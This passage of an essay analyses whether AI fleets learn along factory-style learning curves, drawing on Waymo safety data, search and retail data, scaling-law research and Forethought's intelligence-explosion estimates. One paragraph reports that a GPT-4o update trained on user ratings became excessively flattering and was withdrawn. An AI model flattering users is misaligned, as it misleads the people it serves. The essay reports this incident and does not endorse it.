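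GitHub's Copilot, an older assistant, has a similar record. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model produced 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, but does not say how much of the gain came from users' data. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, tests them offline, has its own engineers use them, and tries the best on a small share of real requests. This process is closer to searching among methods, with users as judges, than to learning through practice.

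Nobody outside these companies seems to have checked any of the gains from live use. Each gain is a comparison between two versions, so the results cannot show whether returns diminished. They do show that a company can collect feedback from a very large number of users and use it to update one set of weights several times a day.

### Self-driving cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, collects recordings from all its cars, turns difficult moments into simulated tests, retrains its software and installs the new version across the fleet. California requires companies that test with a person at the wheel to report "disengagements", when the person takes over or the software hands back control. Waymo's reports give something close to a learning curve for a pooled fleet.

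| Report | Miles in the period | Cumulative miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 424,000 | 0.4 million | 0.80 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 1.1 million | 0.20 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 1.4 million | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 2.7 million | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 4.1 million | 0.08 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 4.8 million | 0.03 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 7.1 million | 0.13 |

Between the 2015 and 2020 reports, Waymo's takeover rate fell by 96%, or about 60% per doubling of miles. A year later it was nearly four times as high, and over the whole period the decline was only 37% per doubling. The jump most likely happened because Waymo was expanding in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs where it had driven before. A fleet that moves on to harder driving as it improves will appear to learn more slowly than it does. Companies also decide which takeovers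 count, and Waymo drove many of its miles outside California, so neither figure is a reliable learning rate.

Crashes are a better measure. Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo staff, found that Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, 85% fewer than the 2.78 for human drivers on comparable roads. By September 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million driverless miles, and Waymo's published comparison showed a reduction of about 80%. The gap with human drivers had not widened after four more doublings of experience, whereas on an 80% curve the injury crash rate would have fallen by a further 60%.

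The apparent plateau may partly reflect the fleet's entry into new cities in the meantime. Some of the remaining crashes would also happen however well the software drove, because other drivers run into Waymo's cars. Serious crashes were down by about 90% in the later figures, but they are so rare that the earlier record could not give a reliable figure for comparison.

Insurance claims suggest a different trend. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 76% fewer property damage claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers after 3.8 million miles, and 88% fewer after 25.3 million. Relative to humans, the claim rate halved over 2.7 doublings of mileage, a fall of about 22% per doubling, which is close to the standard aircraft curve. However, the first figure is based on about three claims, and one more or one fewer would change the slope a great deal.

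Deaths are even rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. As the fleet improves, its engineers have to wait longer to find out whether it has improved again.

The number of miles driven doesn't explain why Waymo leads Tesla in driverless taxis. By early 2025 Tesla's customers had driven more than three billion miles with the company's driver-assistance software on, over fifty times Waymo's driverless total. If experience alone set the level of skill, that advantage of more than five doublings would have put Tesla ahead. But Tesla began its own taxi service only that June, with an employee in each car. Waymo started years earlier, and its cars carry laser sensors and detailed maps.

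Waymo researchers also trained models on 500,000 hours of driving and found that the error in predicting how cars and pedestrians move falls as a power law in training computation, as it does for language models (Baniodeh et al., 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). Driving in simulation improved with more computation too. This supports a steady learning curve for the software, although computation is a different input from miles driven.

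### Search engines

A search engine learns from what people click. If most people who type a phrase skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third up for everyone. Google has far more of these records than its rivals. In August 2024, an American court that ruled against Google in a monopoly case found that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months. Google therefore collects about 16 times as much data as Bing in the same period, a difference of four doublings.

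The value of the extra records depends on the query. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues found that a small engine can produce results about as good as Google's where it has enough data, and that the overall gap in quality comes from rarer searches. They confirmed that data caused the difference by holding one engine's algorithm fixed and varying the amount of data.

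The long-tail model predicts this, because results for common queries stop improving early and the larger engine's advantage lies in the many phrases that the smaller one has little data on. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct phrases that the court cited, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. With the tail used earlier for the consulting example (β = 0.5), an engine with a sixteenth of the data would receive unfamiliar queries about 2.5 times as often. Nobody has fitted that tail to real queries, so the number only shows that the gap could be large.

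Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little sign that accuracy suffered when search engines shortened the time they kept users' records. Old records may be less useful than new ones because people search for new things. If so, the stock of experience levels off, as it does for any learner that forgets. Schaefer and Sapi found in Yahoo's search records that results improved with the number of past searches for the same phrase, and improved faster when the engine also had longer histories of the individual users. Pooling across users and learning about each one were complements in their data, so a company that has only one of the two benefits less from it.

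### Retail forecasts

Amazon forecasts the sales of each product it stocks. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used its sales data to separate two kinds of experience: the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which a product has been on sale, T. In theory the forecast error shrinks in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

With 100 products and 100 weeks of history, the two terms are 0.1 each and the sum is 0.2. Increasing the products to a million lowers the sum to 0.101, and adding more can't bring it below 0.1. Quadrupling the history to 400 weeks halves the second term, but the retailer has to wait almost six years for the extra data. Both inputs have diminishing returns, and the scarcer one limits how far the sum can fall.

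Adding products helped less than the theory suggested. Forecasts improved as a product's history grew, but the number of products had essentially no effect. The longer working paper reports that accuracy also improved over time when the amount of data was held constant, which the team attributed to better models and technology. The effects of experience and the passage of time are usually hard to distinguish, but one company's records allowed the team to estimate them separately.

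For a fleet of consultants, N would be the number of clients and T the time spent with each. If consulting worked like Amazon's forecasts, the millionth client would teach the fleet almost nothing about serving the first, and the fleet would get better at serving each client mainly by spending more time with that client. But much depends on the method. Amazon researchers reported about the same time that DeepAR, a neural network trained on many related products at once, was around 15% more accurate than the best earlier methods. Adding products may have improved Amazon's forecasts so little partly because the forecasting systems could not make good use of other products' histories.

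### What deployed language models learn now

Transformer's early 2026 overview, *Teaching AI to learn*, explains that developers freeze a model's weights at release, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. Cursor's models are the clearest exception. Elsewhere, small add-on sets of trained weights allow minor adjustments but not large new skills.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The products that the large laboratories launched in autumn 2026 don't provide one. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, describes OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, agents that keep working after the user leaves. Dots and Muse also carry information from one session to the next, but they keep it as context and memory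 for one user. Nothing in the companies' descriptions suggests that a lesson from one user's Dot reaches another's. No large laboratory appears to have announced a general model whose shared weights improve continually from all its customers' work.

Some start-ups retrain the model's weights separately for each customer. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, which has 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million, connects an open model to a company's software, collects feedback on its work and retrains it automatically. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers. The account of how well this works comes from Trajectory itself. A firm that retrains its own copy learns from its own experience, but it doesn't share the gain with other firms and might object if somebody else did.

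AI laboratories pool users' experience, but slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic both train later models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, so a lesson may reach everyone after months. Neither has published a measurement of how much this contributes. Learning from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI began training GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and within days it withdrew the update because the model had become excessively flattering. Users had rewarded behavior that OpenAI did not want, and the company concluded that their ratings had weakened another training signal that kept flattery in check.

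Google's Nested Learning, a research prototype, goes further by giving a network some layers that update quickly and others that change slowly, to protect old knowledge. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just reduces forgetting a little. He added that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas workers pick out the lessons from their day themselves.

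### Does the leader pull further ahead?

A data flywheel protects a leader only if more use improves the product and a better product attracts more use. There is reasonable evidence that more use improves the product, though the gains fade fastest on common cases. Whether a lead grows depends on whether the better product attracts more use.

In December 2025, Patel expected competition to stay fierce, and suspected that each advance reaches the other companies through rumours, reverse engineering and staff who change employers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, he instead predicted accelerating returns for the leader. He also expected laboratories to compete for experience by subsidising customers who let a model train on their sessions, and perhaps by withholding the best models from those who refuse.

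A small calculation shows what separates the two positions. Let the leader have R times the follower's experience, and let both be on the same learning curve with exponent b. The leader's cost is then lower by a factor of R^b. Suppose that customers respond so that a 1% lower relative cost brings σ% (sigma) more relative use. The leader then receives

R^(b × σ)

times as much new work as the follower. Its lead grows only if this is more than R, which requires b × σ to be above 1. On an 80% curve, σ has to exceed 3.1. This is the condition for explosive growth again, except that σ includes customers won from rivals.

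If σ is 2, a leader with twice the follower's experience receives 1.56 times as much new work, so its twofold lead gradually shrinks. If σ is 5, it receives three times as much, and the lead widens. Nobody has measured σ for AI work over a long period. The summer sale on OpenRouter implied a value well above 5 for one model, but most of the new users soon left, and in web search people respond weakly to quality. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of them chose to keep it, which suggests that many had stayed with Google without knowing how good the alternative was.

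The switching costs that Patel predicted in 2026 would lower σ. They would keep the follower's customers in place as well as the leader's, so the better product would win fewer customers from its rival. Lock-in protects current profits and market shares, but it slows the flywheel that was supposed to increase them. Lock-in and the flywheel could still reinforce each other while the market is growing quickly, because new customers face no switching costs.

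If experience doubles every six months at two companies and one releases its model four months earlier, the gap in Patel's Mythos example, that company is two thirds of a doubling ahead in the long run. On an 80% curve, its cost is then 14% lower, which is valuable to a seller but not decisive. Leakage of experience to rivals also limits the advantage. Memory chip makers learned about 30% as much from a unit of a rival's output as from a unit of their own. At that rate, even a leader with all the direct experience would have only 3.3 times the follower's effective experience and a cost at most 32% lower.

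### What economists add about lasting leads

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that compete for one buyer after another while each firm's costs fall with its own sales. Under fairly general conditions the leader is more likely to win the next sale, because keeping a lead is worth more to it than catching up is to the follower, and it sets its price accordingly. Unlike under a pure power law, learning in the model ends after a fixed number of sales, so a follower that survives eventually reaches the leader's cost.

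In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller model two competing firms whose user data makes innovation cheaper. They find that such markets tip towards one firm under mild conditions. After that, both firms have less reason to innovate, because the follower doesn't expect to catch up and the leader can stay ahead with less innovation.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish learning across users, where each user's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within one user's history. Which firm wins depends on the shape of the learning curve, the firms' starting stocks of data and what customers expect. In an earlier article for managers, they gave smart thermostats as an example where a lead in data is worth little, because any rival's thermostat can also learn a household's habits in a few days. In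 driver-assistance systems, by contrast, more data stays valuable for a long time because it covers more rare situations. For AI workers, this suggests that a lead would last in occupations with many rare situations and high stakes, and would be brief elsewhere.

The record of AI companies mostly supports Patel's earlier view. GitHub released Copilot in 2021 and had collected feedback from many programmers before Cursor had a product. Cursor still grew into a serious rival, and Cursor (2026) announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had bought it. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had caught up with the leading laboratories, and he credited computing power, investment and scientific work. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder model beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI on some tests, by Meta's own figures.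 If users' experience had been the main source of quality, a company that had fallen behind should have found it much harder to catch up.

None of these followers had to overtake a general model that improved every day from all its customers' work, so their success is evidence against the old flywheels but only weak evidence against the one that Patel now expects. Switching remains easy. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the company promised to keep offering a choice of models and now offers Anthropic's and Google's in its terminal tool too. A programmer there can switch to a better model in seconds, which gives the high σ that a flywheel needs, but can switch away just as quickly when another laboratory takes the lead.

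## Could AI learn along a curve of another shape?

The forecasts so far assume that an AI fleet learns along the same kind of curve as factories. An AI system could do better in three ways. It could start at a lower cost, the C₁ in Wright's formula, and save the same percentage per doubling. It could have a larger exponent b, so that each doubling saves a larger percentage. Or its cost could follow a different formula, for example by halving with every additional 100,000 jobs.

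### What each change is worth

The table compares these changes with an ordinary 80% curve. The steeper curve starts at twice the cost, which puts it at a disadvantage.

| Jobs done | 80% curve | 80% curve, half the starting cost | 70% curve, twice the starting cost | Cost halves every 100,000 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 50 |
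| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.063 | 0.005 | practically 0 |

Halving the starting cost also halves the cost of every later job, the same reduction as 8.6 times the experience would bring. The 70% curve falls below the 80% curve after about 37 jobs, and after a billion jobs its cost is 27 times lower. The exponential curve stays above the 80% curve until about job 620,000, but by the millionth job its cost is twelve times lower.

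A lower starting cost still helps. If a fleet doubles its experience every year, halving the starting cost puts it about three years ahead. But this doesn't change the percentage by which the cost falls each year, or whether falling prices and rising demand lead to explosive growth, which depends on b and not C₁. Lowering the starting cost changes the long-run pace only if it happens repeatedly, as when a laboratory regularly releases better models.

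### Does the exponent belong to the learner or to the data?

Novikov claims that the environment determines the shape of a learning curve more than the learner does. Researchers can partly test this by training different language models on the same text.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent from two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they found to be roughly n^(−β). A model can use a link only if it is stronger than the random noise in its training sample, and with P tokens of text that noise shrinks as 1/√P. The longest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). The second measurement is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is known,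 with the remaining avoidable uncertainty falling as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of simple stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of about 0.185, so each doubling of text removes 12% of the avoidable loss. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent is about 0.141, and each doubling removes 9%. When the team trained models from scratch, the measured curves were consistent with both predictions. On the stories, two different model designs gave compatible slopes.

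These were small models that used only a few tens of tokens of context, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The exponent also depends somewhat on the learner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents, and they cite an artificial language that another type of network learned faster than the usual type did. They do not rule out that an undiscovered kind of learner has a larger exponent on real text.

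Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from general features of today's models and that the data mostly changes the coefficients. In their account, the avoidable loss, the part that more training can remove, falls as the inverse cube root of training time, or 21% per doubling. When a laboratory increases model size and data together, each doubling of computation removes 11% of the avoidable loss. They suggest that the smaller exponents Cagnetta and colleagues predict describe an early stage of training.

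Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Yet both theories imply that most improvements to current models lower the starting point without changing the slope. Liu and Gore's example is Muon, a newer training algorithm that seems to speed up learning by a constant factor while keeping a similar exponent.

### Choosing which experience to learn from

Most of what a learner sees is repetition. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that discarding the repetition could, in principle, replace the power law with much faster improvement.

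Their theory concerns a perceptron, a simple program that learns to separate two classes of examples with a straight boundary. If the examples are random, the error falls in proportion to 1 divided by their number, so halving it takes twice as many. Examples far from the boundary are easy and soon teach the program nothing new. Those close to it are hard and show more precisely where it runs. The method has four steps:

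1. Train a rough version of the program briefly on all the examples.
2. Use it to rank the examples from easy to hard.
3. Keep only the hardest.
4. Train a new program on those.

If the method always keeps the same fraction of examples, say a fifth, the error drops exponentially at first but then returns to the old power law. For the error to keep falling exponentially, the fraction kept has to shrink as the collection grows. Each additional example then stays informative, whereas with random examples the information per example falls towards zero.

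The ranking must also be accurate. If the rough program's boundary is off by 10 degrees, there is eventually no benefit in keeping less than 24% of the examples, and if it is off by 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Once the fraction kept reaches this limit, the error follows a power law again. The best strategy also depends on the amount of data, and a learner with few examples should keep the easy ones because it has to get the basics right first.

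Sorscher and colleagues found faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers on three standard datasets. In one test, a pre-trained model trained further on a selected 10% of a small image collection did as well as one trained further on all of it. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where their best low-resource method could discard about 20% of the images without loss and most ranking methods did poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic, contending that methods that score and rank examples are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% or less of the data, and so cannot beat the power law. If that is right, these methods cannot produce exponential improvement, which depends on keeping an ever smaller share.

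Sorscher and colleagues count the examples that the program trains on after selection. A fleet has to do a job before it can decide whether the job was worth learning from, so pruning reduces the computation needed for training but not the number of jobs the fleet must do. In the long-tail example with β = 0.5, a million jobs contain about 14,000 different situations. Perfect selection would keep one example of each, about 1.4% of the jobs. The unfamiliar share would then fall 29% per doubling of examples kept (an exponent of 1/2), but still 21% per doubling of jobs done (an exponent of 1/3). The steeper curve is still a power law and not an exponential, because the rare situations have to be learned one by one.

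Choosing what to try next speeds up learning more than sorting what has already happened. Suppose a fleet wants to find the highest price that one type of customer will accept, somewhere between $0 and $1,000. Narrowing the range to $1 takes about 2,000 attempts if the fleet tries prices at random, but only ten if it always tries the middle of the remaining range. Each of those ten attempts halves the uncertainty, so the uncertainty falls exponentially. Sorscher and colleagues cite an older result of this type, in which a group of learners asks for the answer to whichever question they disagree about most.

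Such gains require one underlying rule, freedom to choose the next test, and trustworthy answers. A laboratory can arrange these conditions for software tests or simulations. A consulting fleet mostly takes the jobs that clients bring, and a client may refuse for reasons unrelated to price.

### Learning the rule instead of the cases

The long-tail model assumes that each situation must be learned separately, but many rare situations are new combinations of familiar elements. Suppose each case has five features, each with ten equally likely values, which makes 100,000 possible cases. A learner that masters each case separately needs about 370,000 jobs before it can handle 97% of new ones. A learner that works out what each value means, and can combine what it has learned, needs only about 50.

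The result depends on how many exceptions there are. Suppose that, in the long-tail example with β = 0.5, general rules cover nine tenths of the cases that would otherwise be unfamiliar, however much experience the fleet has. The fleet then fails on a tenth as many jobs as before. Achieving the same reduction through experience alone would take a thousand times as many jobs. But each doubling still removes only 21% of the remaining failures, so in the terms of the first table, the rules lower the starting failure rate without changing the gain per doubling.

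If the rules also have a long tail, but a shorter one than the cases, the exponent rises. With a β of 1 instead of 0.5, each doubling would remove 29% of the unfamiliar share. The curve becomes roughly exponential only if a limited number of rules covers everything, as with the five features. So whether generalisation changes the curve's shape depends on the work as well as the learner, since tax law probably has many genuine exceptions and arithmetic has none.

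### How far behind people are AI systems?

AI systems mostly need many more examples than people do to learn a new skill. Patel questions whether this has changed much in recent years in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He attributes most recent progress to more and better training data.

He mainly compares models with a child, who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour and so takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times more. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion. The gap persists after initial training. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and scoring guides. The model then attempts each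 task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

Patel considers the objection that larger models need less data. Liu and Gore's formula shows why this doesn't help much. With D for the data, N for the size of the model and L₀ for the loss that nothing can remove, the loss is

L = c_D / D^(1/3) + c_N / N^(1/3) + L₀

When a laboratory divides its computation in the best way, the first two terms are equal. An infinitely large model would make the second term vanish, so the first could double without raising the loss. Because the first term shrinks with the cube root of the data, letting it double cuts the data needed to one eighth. Patel gets about a tenth from an earlier version of the formula. Either reduction is far smaller than a factor of thousands or more.

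Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for us. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a model keeps in terabytes of weights. A child also sees and feels much more than it reads, perhaps the equivalent of tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people receive far less sensory input and are just as intelligent.

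Two readers of the essay raised further points in comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. One argued that the loss is an unfair measure because people would do badly at predicting the next token, and that a model may need less data than a person to learn a language from material in its context. The other argued that a small improvement in the loss can produce a large improvement in skill, so a somewhat better model might suddenly learn much faster. Neither gave measurements.

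Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". His figures show a large gap, but they compare humans and AI at only one level of skill, which isn't enough to determine a slope. If human and AI learning both had an exponent of 1/3, and humans needed a million times less data, the human curve would have a coefficient a hundred times lower and run parallel to the AI curve on log-log axes. Closing the gap would then be a huge but one-time gain. People's own improvement also slows with practice, so a fleet that learned as efficiently as a person would still have diminishing returns.

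An inefficient learner can still be profitable. Patel notes that a laboratory can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, while a person who needed to read all the code on the internet before writing any would never find a job.

### Could automated research produce a better learner?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the gap to close. Its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a sequence in which AI systems first automate AI research, then use that research to find a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, and only then learn the rest of the economy's jobs.

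At that point, data would no longer be scarce. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

The argument depends on a distinction between a trained model and the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the method used to train AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works for both games. The Transformer, the network design that most language models use, was developed for text but also works for images and robots. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna but can learn physics. Forethought therefore expects a method found through digital tasks to transfer to other work. Unlike evolution, an AI laboratory could deliberately test whether its methods transfer.

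These examples show that learning methods can be general, but not that they can be both general and efficient. AlphaZero played millions of matches against itself to master each game, with exact rules that determined who had won. The human brain is both general and efficient, which proves that such a learner is possible, but we don't know how long it would take to find one. Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved. It hopes for gains from learning from material held in context, which already needs far fewer examples than training does, from practice data that the AI produces itself, and from entirely new designs.

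Forethought also describes two obstacles that would slow automated research. Today's models understand current methods because people have written millions of pages about them, but nobody will have written about a method that an AI has just invented. Training data also gets harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can supply. Forethought treats both obstacles as slowing every step of progress. If each step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, but would have been faster than the one before, progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if these obstacles more than doubled the duration of the acceleration.

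A constant tax can't stop an acceleration, but Forethought gives little evidence that the tax would stay constant. Data better than any human's might become harder to produce with each step, which would raise the tax.

Access to data could limit pooling even if the learner were excellent. Many companies see their records as a competitive advantage and refuse to let anyone train on them. Forethought thinks these companies will accept exclusive deals, in which the AI learns from their data but works only for them. That would split the pool, and Forethought acknowledges that learning would be slower.

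If the new learner were as efficient as a person, improving along an 80% curve, 300 years of experience would make it three times as productive as a person with ten years. The cameras would then have to run for about three years, instead of four months, to halve the cost again.

### When does software progress feed on itself?

All this assumes that automated research will accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether it would in a laboratory with a fixed amount of hardware, where AI systems do all the research on improving AI software.

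Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Every later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite progress after eight months.

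Software doublings speed up if the work needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slow down if it grows by more. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last.

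If software efficiency grows as the r-th power of cumulative research, the computation needed for a given amount of AI work follows Wright's law, with a learning exponent of r. The threshold of 1 is the same as for a fleet that learns by doing more tasks on fixed hardware. A power law is therefore enough for an intelligence explosion, provided that each doubling of research more than halves the computation needed and that the computation saved goes back into research.

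Forethought took its estimates of r for narrower fields from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Fall in resources needed per doubling of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 43% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 53% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | 67% |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 91% |

Most of these savings would be unusually large for a factory, but they are uncertain. The estimate for image recognition has a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 and is based on the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because some kinds of improvement multiply one another and the figures exclude new abilities.

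It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a more important reason. All these fields had more computing power every year, so researchers could run more and larger experiments. If computing power stopped growing, progress might depend on methods that work only at scales researchers couldn't reach. In its 2026 paper, Forethought supposes that progress might be half as fast with constant computing power, and accepts that this could plausibly prevent the explosion. For image recognition, halving the speed would reduce r from 1.4 to 0.7, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

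A range of 0.5 to 2 for r means that progress could either speed up or slow down. Even if it slowed, it could be fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

The reinforcement learning figure bears most directly on whether AI could become a better learner, since it measures how much practice an AI system needs to reach a given level in video games. Forethought cites estimates that the amount needed halved every 10 to 18 months. At that pace, closing a million-fold gap would take 17 to 30 years. Automated research might close it far faster, but a rate measured on games may not apply to language or paid work.

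### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Critics of the explosion often point to the diminishing returns of research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole has halved about every 13 years.

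These findings don't rule out an explosion, because r already includes the growing difficulty. Chip density doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, while research effort grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Forethought reports similar values, about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware overall. Although ideas became much harder to find, each doubling of research still brought several doublings of performance. Progress didn't accelerate, because better chips did not create more engineers.

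The same calculation for the whole economy gives an r of about a third, far below the threshold. It isn't clear which comparison suits AI software better. The measured fields are more like chips than like the whole economy, but all of them, including chips, had growing budgets and equipment. Forethought also accepts that r must eventually fall towards zero, because a given amount of hardware can do only so much. The acceleration would end once r fell below 1, and nobody knows how far beyond human ability that would happen.

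If software did improve quickly, a fleet would benefit because each new model would be better and start at a lower cost, whatever the shape of its learning curve on the job.

### Telling a steeper curve from a new form

The clearest sign is how much more experience a fleet needs each time it halves its errors. The table shows a fleet's error rate falling from 8% to 1%. The second row has half the errors of the first at every level of experience.

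| Type of learning | Jobs to reach 8% | Jobs to reach 4% | Jobs to reach 2% | Jobs to reach 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% curve | 1,000 | 8,600 | 74,000 | 640,000 |
| 80% curve, lower start | 120 | 1,000 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 70% curve | 1,000 | 3,800 | 15,000 | 57,000 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

On a power law, every halving multiplies the required experience by the same factor, which is 8.6 on the 80% curve and 3.8 on the steeper 70% curve. On the exponential curve, each halving takes the same number of additional jobs, so the factor shrinks towards 1.

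Equivalently, a company could give the fleet the same number of new jobs at different stages and measure how much the errors fall each time. On the 70% curve, 1,000 more jobs cut the errors by 30% if the fleet has already done 1,000, but by only about 0.5% if it has done 100,000. On the exponential curve, they halve the errors both times. This test is the practical version of Sorscher and colleagues' measure of information per example.

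A test can give a false positive because many ordinary curves start slowly, which looks like acceleration. With an imperfect selection of examples, the error can also fall exponentially for a while and then return to a power law, so the measurement has to continue for many doublings. A series of better models can make a power law look steeper than it is, and the doubling of learning speed that ByteDance Seed reports came from such a series. A proper test would keep the model and the training method fixed, count every job done rather than only those kept for training, measure errors on jobs that resemble the fleet's real work, and allow for any floor on the errors.
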